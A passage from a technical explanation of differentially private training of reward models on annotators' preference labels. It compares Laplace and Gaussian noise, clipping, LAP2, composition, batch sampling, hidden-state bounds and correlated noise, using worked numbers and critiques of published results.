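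A developer who overlooks this and sets the Laplace scale to C/ε adds half the necessary noise. The bound on the probability ratio becomes e^(2ε), so a system with an advertised ε of 1 has an actual ε of 2. An observer who starts from even odds could then become 88% certain of a label, when the developer promised at most 73%.

*Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* avoids this mistake by clipping each gradient to an ℓ1 norm of C/2. Any two clipped gradients then differ by at most C, which justifies its noise scale of C/ε.

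When the texts are public, the device can do better by clipping ∇z itself to length C and then multiplying it by σ(z) − y. Flipping the label then changes the result by at most C. The gradient can be almost as long as C, while the C/2 rule allows only half that length for the same noise. The running example already works this way, since the developer limits x to a length of 1. Its sensitivity in the ℓ2 norm is 1, so applying the 2C rule would add twice as much noise as necessary. This method protects only the label. If the text is secret too, the neighbouring dataset may contain a different comparison whose gradient points in any direction, so the limit is 2C again.

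### One private step

With a trusted party that sees the true gradients, a single private training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each comparison in the batch at the current weights, using clipping or normalised features to limit what a flip can change.
2. Add up the gradients.
3. For every coordinate of the sum, draw a fresh random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the ℓ1 sensitivity, and add it.
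4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

In the local model, the devices carry out step 3 on their own gradients before the server adds them up.

The running example limits x in the ℓ2 norm, but the Laplace mechanism needs a limit in the ℓ1 norm. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality supplies one. For a vector with d coordinates,

‖x‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖x‖₂

The two sides are equal when all the coordinates have the same size. With 1,024 weights, √d is 32, so flipping a label can change the gradient by up to 32 in the ℓ1 norm. At ε = 1 the Laplace scale is therefore 32, and the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 45. The noise vector's length is about √1024 × 45, or 1,450.

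The gradients are much shorter than this. If training starts with all weights at zero, each gradient has a length of at most 0.5. The sum of the 500 gradients in a batch then has a length of at most 250, which it reaches only if they all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, the sum would have a length of about 11.

These lengths make the noise look somewhat worse than it is. The noise spreads evenly over 1,024 directions, with a standard deviation of only 45 in each, so 250 units of agreement in one direction would still stand out. They would not stand out in the local model, where five hundred separate noise vectors add up to a length of about 32,400, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 in every direction.

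The developer can add slightly less noise by using the actual ℓ1 norm of each x, which is public, instead of the limit of 32. For vectors that point in random directions, the norm is usually about 25.5, a fifth less than the limit.

### Why Laplace noise suffers from many coordinates

Gaussian noise needs only the ℓ2 sensitivity, which is 1 in the running example. The classical formula for its standard deviation is

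σ_noise = (Δ₂/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ₂ is the ℓ2 sensitivity. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ this gives 5.3 per coordinate, and the noise vector has a length of about 170. Mohammady and colleagues state the formula for ε below 1, so the example sits right at its edge. An exact numerical calculation shows that 4.2 is enough, for a length of 135.

When Δ₂ is 1, Laplace noise has a length of about √2·d/ε, while Gaussian noise from the classical formula has a length of about √(2d · ln(1.25/δ))/ε. The ratio of the Laplace length to the Gaussian length is √d/√ln(1.25/δ), or about √d/3.7 when δ = 10⁻⁶. At that δ, Laplace noise is shorter with fewer than 14 coordinates, but it is 8.5 times as long with 1,024 coordinates and about 270 times as long with a million.

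Clipping in the ℓ1 norm helps only if the gradients are concentrated on a few coordinates, because such gradients lose little of their length. Suppose the developer shrinks every x to an ℓ1 norm of at most 1. The Laplace scale at ε = 1 falls from 32 to 1, and the noise vector's length falls to 45. But an x with 1,024 entries of equal size also shrinks by a factor of 32, so the largest possible signal from a batch drops from 250 to about 8 and the ratio of noise to signal stays the same.

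Mohammady and colleagues use volumes to illustrate the problem. The vectors with an ℓ1 norm below C fill 64% of the area of the ℓ2 disc in two dimensions, but only about one part in 60 billion of the ℓ2 ball in twenty. Volume exaggerates the damage, because ℓ1 clipping leaves a gradient at most √d times shorter than ℓ2 clipping would, but their experiments show that this much shrinkage is still harmful. They trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, to tell positive from negative sentences in the SST-2 dataset. With Laplace noise and ℓ1 clipping, it scored between 49% and 50.3% at every ε from 0.54 to 3.74, which is no better than guessing.

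Gaussian noise also reduces accuracy when a developer trains a whole network. Jiang and colleagues ran DP-SGD on a preference dataset with a model of about 3 billion weights, at ε = 16. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.37 per weight, which over 3 billion weights gives a noise vector about 20,000 long. The sum of 64 gradients, each clipped to a length of 1, has a length of at most 64. After one pass through the data, the model ranked the two answers as the human annotators had in 55% of test comparisons, against 64% without noise. Clipping limits between 0.1 and 100 brought no clear improvement. The ε of 16 also assumes a sensitivity of 1. If a label flip moves a clipped gradient by 2, the same noise would guarantee only an ε of about 40.

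A pure guarantee would need a lot of noise even without the ℓ1 norm. It can rest on ℓ2 sensitivity if the device draws the noise vector n as a whole, with a random direction and a density proportional to exp(−ε‖n‖₂/Δ₂). *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) mentions high-dimensional variants of Laplace noise as a possible improvement on independent noise in every coordinate. In the running example, noise drawn as a whole would have an average length of 1,024, only 29% less than the 1,450 for independent noise, and its length would still grow in proportion to d. A mechanism could avoid this growth by adding noise only along x, since flipping a label moves the gradient only in that direction.

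### What one noisy gradient usually reveals

The pure bound holds for every possible output, including outputs that will never occur in practice. To see what an observer usually learns, it helps to look at the privacy loss, which Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, define as the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities on two neighbouring datasets. The output is random, so the loss is random too. For Laplace noise n and a flip that changes the gradient by x, it is

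loss = Σ_j ( |n_j + x_j| − |n_j| ) / b

If n_j has the same sign as x_j, coordinate j adds |x_j|/b to the loss. If the signs differ, it subtracts the same amount unless n_j is smaller in magnitude than x_j, which is rare with this much noise. In the running example, the scale b is 32. If every entry of x has magnitude 1/32, each coordinate contributes about +1/1,024 or −1/1,024, with nearly equal probability.

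The loss reaches its limit of 1 only if all 1,024 signs are the same, which has a probability of 1 in 2^1024, or about 1 in 10^308. Normally the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √1024/1,024 = 1/32, so a typical output changes the observer's odds by about 3%.

The two labels are then about as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions whose means differ by 1/32 of a standard deviation. An observer who starts from even odds and sees one noisy gradient can guess the label correctly at most 51% of the time, whereas the pure guarantee would allow up to 73%. If the developer accepts δ = 10⁻⁶, the same noise gives an ε of about 0.12.

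The loss is also small when x has a single large entry. Its ℓ1 norm is then only 1, so with a scale of 32 the loss cannot exceed 1/32. The pure bound is high only for gradients with many entries of similar size, and for those it is practically impossible to reach. Most of the noise in the running example therefore protects against outputs that will practically never occur. The extra noise does allow a label to be reused more times, since small losses take many repetitions to add up to a large one.

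The calculation also allows a fairer comparison with Gaussian noise. When x has many small entries, the distance between the two labels, in standard deviations, is ‖x‖₂/b for Laplace noise and ‖x‖₂/σ_noise for Gaussian noise. Since the standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2·b, this distance is about √2 times as large for a Laplace noise vector as for a Gaussian one of the same length. In high dimensions, a developer who accepts δ > 0 could therefore use Laplace noise with a modest increase in noise instead of a factor of √d, but would need a proof that the guarantee holds for every possible gradient.

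### Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping

Mohammady and colleagues designed LAP2 to provide such a proof. It clips gradients in the ℓ2 norm, adds independent Laplace noise to every coordinate, and allows a δ above zero. When batches are not randomly sampled, the proof has four steps.

The first step considers one coordinate, in which the two gradients differ by a. For a whole number λ, the method computes the average of e^(λ·loss). Large values of λ give more weight to rare, revealing outputs. With η = λ + 1, the average is

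F(a, η) = [ η·e^((η−1)a/b) + (η−1)·e^(−ηa/b) ] / (2η − 1)

Second, the noise in different coordinates is independent, so the averages multiply and their logarithms add, giving α(λ) = Σ_j log F(|x_j|, η).

This total depends on the gradient, but a guarantee must hold for every gradient, so the third step finds a vector whose total is at least as large as that of any clipped gradient. If a gradient has an ℓ2 norm of at most C, its k largest entries sum to at most C√k, again by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The vector with entries C(√i − √(i−1)), which begins C, 0.41C, 0.32C, 0.27C, reaches this limit for every k, so it majorizes every clipped gradient. Because log F increases with a at a growing rate, a theorem about majorization implies that this vector's α(λ) is at least as large as that of any clipped gradient.

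The last step turns α(λ) into an ordinary privacy guarantee. For any λ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ = exp(α(λ) − λε). The software tries many values of λ, keeps the best one, and searches for the smallest noise scale b that meets the target.

The comparison vector is longer than any clipped gradient can be, so the method overestimates the loss. With 1,024 coordinates its ℓ2 norm is 1.65C, and with 125 million it is 2.4C. This is a small price next to √d, which would be 32 and about 11,000. For one step of the running example, with a flip that changes the gradient by at most 1, the method leads to a Laplace scale of about 6.6:

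| Noise at ε = 1 | Scale (Laplace) or standard deviation (Gaussian) | Length of noise vector | δ | Best guess from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, pure guarantee | 32 | 1,450 | 0 | 51% |
| Laplace, LAP2 | 6.6 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 54% |
| Gaussian, classical formula | 5.3 | 170 | 10⁻⁶ | 54% |
| Gaussian, exact calculation | 4.2 | 135 | 10⁻⁶ | 55% |

LAP2 reduces the Laplace noise almost fivefold, but the noise vector is still about twice as long as the Gaussian one. In exchange, the Laplace noise keeps a pure, though weaker, guarantee. At a scale of 6.6, the privacy loss cannot exceed 32/6.6, or about 4.8, whereas the loss from Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

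Mohammady and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise on several tasks. The table gives the test accuracy of a small image classifier on handwritten digits (MNIST) and of RoBERTa-base on SST-2.

| Task | ε | Gaussian | Laplace, ℓ1 clipping | LAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.42 | 97.27% | 51.82% | 96.82% |
| MNIST | 2.53 | 97.19% | 46.67% | 96.90% |
| MNIST | 1.68 | 97.42% | 28.82% | 95.39% |
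| MNIST | 0.88 | 96.08% | 16.44% | 93.29% |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 87.44% | 10.40% | 78.96% |
| SST-2 | 3.74 | 90.31% | 50.34% | 90.11% |
| SST-2 | 1.16 | 89.65% | 50.21% | 83.32% |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 89.23% | 50.15% | 89.14% |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 87.16% | 48.97% | 87.88% |

LAP2 performs much better than ordinary Laplace noise, but its results against Gaussian noise are mixed. On MNIST, Gaussian noise did better at every ε, and its lead was largest under the strictest privacy. On SST-2, LAP2 led by 0.7 points at ε = 0.54, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract. But it fell more than six points behind at ε = 1.16, where it needed less noise and so should have done better than at 0.54. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, LAP2 scored 60.87% at ε = 0.52, against 80.41% for Gaussian noise. LAP2 clearly beat Gaussian noise on a text-generation task with DistilGPT-2,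 a small language model, and led by one to two points on an image task with a larger network. Such large differences in both directions suggest that tuning or chance considerably affected the results.

The paper is also inconsistent about large models. Its conclusion calls LAP2 a scalable option for them, but its analysis recommends the method for small and medium-sized networks because adding up the losses of millions of coordinates inflates the bound. The results show nearly the opposite pattern, with LAP2 consistently underperforming on the small MNIST network and its wins coming on larger ones.

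The reported values of ε have a more serious problem. They rely on random sampling of batches, which lowers the privacy loss because an observer can't be sure that a given example was used. Mohammady and colleagues calculate this reduction separately for each coordinate and then add up the results. That would be valid if a separate batch were sampled for each coordinate, but an example that enters a batch affects all the coordinates at once.

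The error is easy to see with Gaussian noise, because rotating the axes doesn't change the noise distribution. So a gradient along one axis must have the same privacy loss as a gradient of equal length spread over a thousand axes. But calculating the effect of sampling coordinate by coordinate makes the second gradient's loss appear smaller. The comparison vector's extra length may make up for this in some settings, but the proof doesn't establish that it does. LAP2's wins over Gaussian noise are therefore weak evidence, especially since Laplace noise of the same length should reveal more. The objection doesn't apply to a single step on a fixed batch, so the scale of 6.6 for the running example still holds.

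### Other noise shapes

A team with some of the same members had used the majorization argument a few months earlier in *PLRV-O* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which draws the Laplace scale at random and then draws the noise with that scale. Ordinary Laplace noise has one adjustable number, which sets both the privacy and the damage to training. A random scale has two, which the developer can tune, along with the clipping limit, to suit the length of training and the size of the model.

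They report large gains in accuracy over Gaussian noise. At an ε of about 0.5, an image classifier reached 94.03% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, compared with 83.93%. At an ε of about 0.2, a larger version of RoBERTa reached 92.20% on SST-2, compared with 50.25%. However, the method adds up sampled coordinates in the same way as LAP2, so its values of ε are open to the same doubt. The Gaussian baseline also seems weak. In the LAP2 experiments, the same type of image classifier reached 96.90% on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5, which is better than the new method's result. The two training set-ups may differ, but a ten-point advantage that a better baseline can erase is weak evidence that the new noise is better.

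Rinberg and colleagues tested more broadly whether the shape of the noise matters. They used a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|u|^β/s), where s sets the width. The noise is Laplace at β = 1 and Gaussian at β = 2, with a continuous range in between. For each β they clipped gradients in the matching norm, such as ℓ1 for β = 1 and ℓ2 for β = 2. Matching the norm makes the privacy calculation independent of the number of coordinates, although the gradients still lose more of their length at small β.

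They trained networks on two image collections, a table of census records, and a set of film reviews, tuning the other settings separately for each β. Gaussian noise did at least as well as every other shape they tried. On CIFAR-10, the best β was 2 at ε = 1, 2 and 3. The differences were mostly modest. A flatter-topped distribution might do better, but the experiments stopped at β = 2 because the privacy calculation becomes much slower beyond it.

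The shape of the noise mattered less when noise was added to only a few counts. In another experiment, Rinberg and colleagues had 250 models vote on the correct label for an image, then added noise to the vote count for each of ten labels. Accuracy was about the same for values of β from 1 to 2.5. Cesar and Rogers found something similar for histograms. Laplace and Gaussian noise gave roughly the same privacy loss at reasonable settings, and Gaussian noise gave less as the number of published results grew.

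## Counting the privacy loss when each label is used again

The noise scales calculated so far protect a label in a single noisy gradient. With clipping, the same scale keeps the privacy loss to at most 1 at every step, but the loss over the whole run can exceed 1 because each further use of the label gives the observer another noisy measurement of the same bit.

In the linear reward model, the server can easily combine these measurements. A noisy gradient is (σ(z) − y)x + n, where n is the noise. The server knows z and x, so it can subtract σ(z)x, which leaves −yx + n. Each time the label is used, −yx stays the same but the noise is new, so the average of k such results is −yx plus noise that is √k times smaller. Cesar and Rogers explain that adding noise to each result isn't enough by itself because many noisy results together converge on the true value.

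At the running example's Laplace scale of 32, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 45. Averaging over 100 releases reduces this to 4.5, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it to 1.4. The observer's best method, which is slightly better than averaging, is to add up the privacy losses of the separate releases. This puts the two possible labels √k/32 standard deviations apart after k releases. If both labels are equally likely at the start, the observer guesses correctly 51% of the time after one release, 56% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 94% after 10,000.

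Training the whole network doesn't prevent this. The direction ∇z then changes from one use to the next, but the server can compute it each time and measure that use's noisy gradient along it.

### How often training uses a label

A label's privacy loss depends on k, the number of noisy releases that use the label directly, which is often much smaller than the number of training steps. In the running example, a pass has 200 steps, but if the developer shuffles the comparisons and splits them into batches, each label enters only one batch, and the other 199 steps add nothing to its privacy loss. Jiang and colleagues prove this by comparing a pass over two datasets that differ in one flipped label. Before the batch containing that label, both datasets produce the same releases. At that batch, the noise limits the privacy loss to ε. Afterward, the flipped label influences training only through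 releases that are already noisy, so the post-processing rule covers the remaining steps. The proof assumes that training processes each comparison once.

With shuffled batches, the number of times each label is used, k, is the number of passes. With full batches, every step uses all 100,000 comparisons, so k is the number of steps, and a run of 200 steps uses every label 200 times.

Developers usually train reward models for very few passes over the data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, says one pass is common practice, but that several recent projects did well with two or more. In its own tests of five set-ups, a second pass raised the average score in four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and lowered it by 2.7 points in the one with the highest learning rate. A third pass then lowered the score in all five. *Command A* (2025), on a language model from the company Cohere, reports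 that reward models memorise so much that their performance collapses on a second pass over the same data. *RLBFF* (2025) trains Bradley-Terry reward models for one pass for the same reason, but trains generative reward models, which write out a verdict, for three.

A single training run therefore uses each label one to three times, but reuse across runs can easily exceed this. *RewardBench 2* reports training 120 reward models with different settings, base models and data. If a developer ran a search of that size on annotators' shared gradients, and every run used all the labels, k would be at least 120. The discarded runs count as much as the chosen one, because the server received their gradients too. Even a few runs add up. *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model made by averaging the weights of four models, each trained on the same data for one or two passes. If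 two of them took one pass and two took two, each label was used six times. A developer can avoid the privacy loss from a search by choosing the settings on public preference data.

Labels also stay in use after the first model is finished. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its reward model in each round of post-training on all the preference data available at the time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The development cycle trains two reward models on the same preferences, one that scores answers separately and one that reads both answers together. If a label from the first version stayed in the collection for all 15, and each reward model took one pass over the data, k would be 30. A guarantee of ε = 1 per use would then become ε = 30 in total.

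Filtering comparisons by annotator agreement also uses the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing each comparison to three annotators and discarding it if fewer than 70% of them agree. Two out of three is only 67%, so a comparison is kept only if all three chose the same answer. Anyone who sees which comparisons remain knows that all three annotators agreed, so a noisy gradient from any one annotator is evidence about the other two labels. Noise on the gradients doesn't protect the labels used in the filter, so the developer has to make the filter private as well or do without it.

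### Basic and advanced composition

The simplest rule for adding up losses is basic composition: k releases with a loss of at most ε each have a total loss of at most kε, and the total guarantee is still pure differential privacy. Because the noise is independent, the probabilities multiply. If each of two noisy gradients is at most e^ε times as likely under one label as under the other, the pair is at most e^(2ε) times as likely. This holds even though the second gradient depends on weights that the first one changed, because the observer has already seen the first gradient and the bound on the second holds for any weights.

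Basic composition adds up the privacy loss for the worst case, in which every release reveals as much as it can and all of them point to the same label. This is unlikely even with randomised response, the most revealing mechanism that satisfies ε = 0.1. It reports the true bit with probability e^0.1/(1 + e^0.1), or 52.5%, and the opposite bit otherwise. A correct report adds 0.1 to the privacy loss and a wrong one subtracts 0.1. On average, 52.5 of 100 reports are right, so the expected total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The total reaches the basic bound of 10 only if all 100 reports are right, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^28.

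Advanced composition ignores such outcomes by accepting a small δ. Its classical form says that k releases of ε each are together (ε′, δ)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The second term is a loose upper bound on the average loss, and the first allows for random variation around that average. The variation grows only in proportion to √k, because losses of opposite sign partly cancel. The average loss grows in proportion to k, but it is much smaller than kε when ε is small.

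Since randomised response is the worst case, it also gives an exact answer. Cesar and Rogers state the formula, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes whose loss exceeds ε′:

δ = Σ_ℓ C(k, ℓ) · (e^(ℓε) − e^(ε′ + (k−ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k

Here ℓ is the number of correct reports, C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of the k reports, and the sum includes only the positive terms. No rule that uses only ε per step can give a smaller total.

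| Uses of the label, at ε = 0.1 each | Basic composition, δ = 0 | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Exact worst case, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 19 |

The advanced formula gives a worse bound than basic composition when a label is used only a few times. At ε = 0.1 and this δ, it starts to help after about 35 uses. Basic composition is therefore the better choice for a reward model trained in three passes, and it also keeps the guarantee pure. The advanced formula matters for full-batch training and for labels that are reused across many runs, but even then its guarantees are weak. A total ε of 6.3 would allow an observer who starts from even odds to become 99.8% certain of a label.

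### Accountants that use the shape of the noise

Each row of the table is calculated as if the mechanism were randomised response. With the actual noise in the running example, the privacy loss is normally far below the pure bound of 1 per use. A privacy accountant, software that tracks the loss over a run, can make use of this if it is given the noise distribution. *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods that replaced the early composition theorems: the moments accountant, Rényi differential privacy and Gaussian differential privacy.

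The first two follow the average of e^(λ·loss) for many values of λ, the same quantity that the LAP2 proof adds up over coordinates. Its logarithm also adds up over steps. At a scale of 32, a use of the label costs practically the same as it would with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 32. Accountants express this cost as a number ρ, which is 1/(2·32²) = 1/2,048 per use, and k uses cost k/2,048. Cesar and Rogers give the rule for converting the total into an ordinary guarantee:

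ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

For 100 uses of a label, ρ is 0.049, which converts to an ε of 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Calculating ε numerically, without converting from ρ, gives a lower value of about 1.4.

| Uses of the label, at scale 32 | Pure bound | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Distance between the labels, in standard deviations | Best guess from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.31 | 56% |
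| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 69% |

If the accounting uses only the fact that each use has ε = 1, the smallest total ε it can give for 100 uses is 84, even with the exact formula. The classical advanced formula would give 224, more than the kε = 100 from basic composition, because its second term exceeds kε whenever ε is above 0.69. A developer who insists on a pure guarantee therefore has a large calculated privacy loss from reuse, although the noise still hides the labels well.

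To keep the total pure privacy loss at 1 over three passes, the developer must give each pass a third of it, which raises the Laplace scale from 32 to 96. The server can average the three noisy measurements of each label, but the result is still noisier than one release at a scale of 32, because the scale has tripled and averaging reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.7. With a fixed pure budget, more passes give the server less information about the labels.

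The developer should also fix the number of uses before training. Most composition bounds assume that the ε of each release was set in advance, so they don't cover a developer who looks at the noisy results and then decides how much noise to add in the next run. Cesar and Rogers relax this assumption for a developer who lists the privacy levels beforehand and uses each of them once, in any order.

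### Random sampling of batches

Another way to reduce the count is to make it uncertain whether a step used the label at all. Suppose that each comparison enters each batch at random with probability q, independently of the others. If the noise gives ε for a comparison that is in the batch, the step's loss falls to ε′, where

e^ε′ = 1 + q(e^ε − 1)

*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) derives this formula for several ways of sampling. For preference labels, the proof is as follows. Let P₀ be the probability density of some output if the comparison is not in the batch, and let P₁ and P₁′ be the densities if it is in the batch with the true label and the flipped label, respectively. The output's overall density is (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ for the true label and (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁′ for the flipped one. Let m be the smaller of P₀ and P₁′. The noise is large enough that flipping the label or removing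 the comparison changes the density by at most a factor of e^ε, so P₁ is at most e^ε·m. The first overall density therefore exceeds the second by at most q(e^ε − 1)m. Since the second is at least m, the ratio of the first to the second is at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1).

In the running example, q is 500/100,000 = 0.005, and a step with ε = 1 has an amplified loss of only 0.0086. The gain over a whole pass is much smaller. Two hundred sampled steps have a total pure loss of 1.7, compared with 1 for a shuffled pass. The pure bound is higher because it includes the possibility that a sampled label enters several batches, although it enters one on average. With δ = 10⁻⁶, advanced composition lowers the sampled total to 0.65.

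The formula applies only if the batches are true random samples, as *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) stresses, so a developer who shuffles the data, as many training libraries do, can't use it. The presence of one comparison must also not reveal much about the rest of the batch. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives an extreme case, a procedure that uses either the whole dataset or none of it. Any single record is then present with probability p, but the output easily shows which case occurred. Sampling whole annotators causes a milder version of the problem. If a device contributes all of its 200 comparisons or none, the noise for one label can't hide whether the device took part, and the formula no longer applies to single labels.

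Most importantly, the observer must not know whose comparisons are in the batch. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) calls this condition "secrecy of the sample" and warns against using the technique if a person's membership in the sample can leak. If the observer knows that a batch contains the comparison, P₀ drops out of both densities and the ratio is e^ε again.

Shared gradients usually violate this condition. In federated learning the server picks the devices for each round, and in the running example it also sends out the comparisons. When each device adds its own noise, the server receives every gradient separately and knows which device sent it. The devices could choose in secret whether to take part, but those that didn't would have to send pure noise, and a secure protocol would have to add up all the contributions. Even cryptographic systems can reveal the sample. One efficient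 sampling method in the 2026 review takes less than 0.1% of the time needed to compute gradients, but it shows the servers which records it selected.

*Counting on Dummies* (2026) considers an observer who sees how many people are in each batch but not who they are. Participants add dummy entries to blur these numbers, which matters when the secret is whether someone took part. Flipping a preference label doesn't change the size of any batch, so the risk to labels comes from the observer knowing who is in each batch.

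Sampling still reduces the privacy loss to outsiders when a trusted party draws the batches secretly and publishes only noisy totals or the final model. The smaller loss doesn't apply to the server that runs the training.

### When only the final model is visible

Composition adds up the privacy loss from every noisy gradient because it assumes that the observer sees them all. If the observer sees only the final weights, the privacy loss can stop growing. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved the first such result for training that continues over many passes. Their bound approaches a constant as the number of steps increases, whereas the composition bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their result covers full-batch training with Gaussian noise and a training loss that is smooth and strongly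 convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a minimum rate in every direction.

This is because later steps cover up the effects of earlier ones. Suppose flipping a label moves the weights slightly at step 10. If the loss is strongly convex, each later step pulls both versions of the weights towards nearly the same minimum and adds fresh noise, so the difference between them shrinks and becomes harder to detect. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) extends the result to mini-batches, including the shuffled ones that most libraries use. When the batches run in a fixed order, records in the first batch of each pass get better protection than those in the last, because more noisy steps follow them.

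Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, managed without strong convexity. They require a convex, smooth loss and a limit D on the distance between any two allowed settings of the weights, which the developer enforces by moving the weights back whenever they leave the permitted region. However different two datasets are, the weights trained on them can then never be more than D apart. The proof uses this fact at a late point in training and counts only the steps after it, which both add to the privacy loss and hide the earlier difference. Up to a constant factor, the loss grows with the number of steps T until

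T ≈ Dn/(Lη)

and then stops. Here n is the number of records, L is the largest possible length of one record's gradient and η is the learning rate.

The linear reward model meets the conditions on the training loss because the logistic loss is convex and smooth. With n = 100,000, L = 1, η = 1 and a region with a diameter of 10, the privacy loss levels off after about a million steps, or 5,000 passes. Reward models are not trained for that long. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the training loss strongly convex, and the privacy loss then levels off after roughly 1/(ηm) steps, where m is the strength of the penalty. With m = 0.01 this is about 100 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the privacy loss could level off within a few passes.

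These conditions exclude training a whole network, whose loss is not convex. Altschuler and Talwar thought that convexity appeared essential. A year later, Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved a bound that levels off for DP-SGD without any convexity, as long as the weights stay in a bounded region. For a given ε, their δ approaches

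δ = pθ / (1 − (1 − p)θ)

where p is the share of the data in each batch and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the region relative to the noise. The limit always exists, but it can be useless. With the running example's p of 0.005, a θ of 0.5 gives a δ of 0.005 and a θ of 0.99 gives 0.33. Reaching 10⁻⁶ would take a θ of about 0.0002, which requires noise large enough at each step to nearly erase what the model has learned.

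More recent work covers more training methods. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) weakens the smoothness condition but still requires convexity, and *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) treats training that estimates its steps from loss values alone. Chen and colleagues cover neural networks with a different algorithm, which trains several copies of the model without noise on separate parts of the data and adds noise only when it merges them for release. Whoever merges the copies sees their noise-free updates, so the method protects against people who download the model but not against the party that trains it.

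None of the results on noisy gradient descent apply to a server that collects shared gradients, because they all require the intermediate steps to stay hidden and the server receives every one. They also assume Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. Developers who publish checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, can't assume that outsiders see only the final weights. Jiang and colleagues assume an observer who has these checkpoints. A developer could truthfully state two guarantees, a weaker one against the server and a stronger one against people who see only the finished reward model.

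### Noise correlated across steps

All the calculations so far use fresh, independent noise at each step. With plain gradient descent, the weights after T steps depend on the sum of all T noisy gradients, so the noise in that sum grows with √T. A trusted party can do better by subtracting at each step part of the noise that it added at the previous one. Instead of n_t, it adds

n_t − λn_(t−1)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Most of the noise then cancels in the sum. With λ = 0.9 and 200 steps, what remains is 1.7 times the noise of a single n_t, compared with 14 times for independent noise.

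Correlated noise is easier for an observer to remove, so each n_t has to be larger. The observer can undo the subtraction by adding λ times the previous running sum to each new result. Each running sum then contains fresh noise n_t and past gradients whose weights shrink with age. A single use of the label shifts successive sums by x, λx, λ²x and so on. The ℓ2 norm of the whole shift is 1/√(1 − λ²) times that of x, or 2.3 times for λ = 0.9. With an accountant that uses the ℓ2 norm, the noise in the final sum is therefore 1.7 × 2.3, or about 4 times that of a single step, still much less than 14 times.

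The advantage grows over repeated passes. The table compares the two kinds of noise in the final sum at the same privacy loss, with λ chosen for the length of training. The figures hold when every pass takes the batches in the same order, so that successive uses of a label are 200 steps apart.

| Passes | Steps | λ | Reduction in noise compared with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.93 | 3.7 times |
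| 3 | 600 | 0.96 | 4.9 times |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 6.5 times |

If the developer reshuffled between passes, a label could be in the last batch of one pass and the first batch of the next. The two shifts would then overlap almost completely, so the developer would have to add more noise.

Matrix mechanisms generalise this idea. They use a matrix to describe the correlations between all the steps, and search for the matrix that leaves the least noise in the running sums at a given privacy loss and number of passes. The reductions in the table overstate the benefit to training, because later gradients correct some of the earlier noise anyway.

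Under a pure guarantee, the scheme with λ does not reduce the noise in the final sum. The shift in the ℓ1 norm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. If b is the scale that one independent release needs, the final sum has noise equivalent to a scale of b√(T − 1 + 1/(1 − λ)²), which is never below the b√T of independent noise. The scheme can help with Laplace noise only if the developer accepts a δ above zero.

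An older method, partial sums, reduces the noise under a pure guarantee, but only in long runs. It adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more consecutive steps. The sum of the first 200 steps, for example, combines a block of 128, a block of 64 and a block of 8. For up to 1,023 steps there are ten block sizes, and each gradient belongs to at most one block of each size, so the noise scale must be ten times as large, but any sum contains the noise of at most ten blocks. After 1,023 steps the total noise is 10 × √10, or 31.6, times the noise of one step, compared with 32.0 times when noise is added to each step independently. The two methods are therefore about equally noisy at 1,000 steps, which is five passes in the running example. After a million steps, partial sums would have about 11 times less noise.

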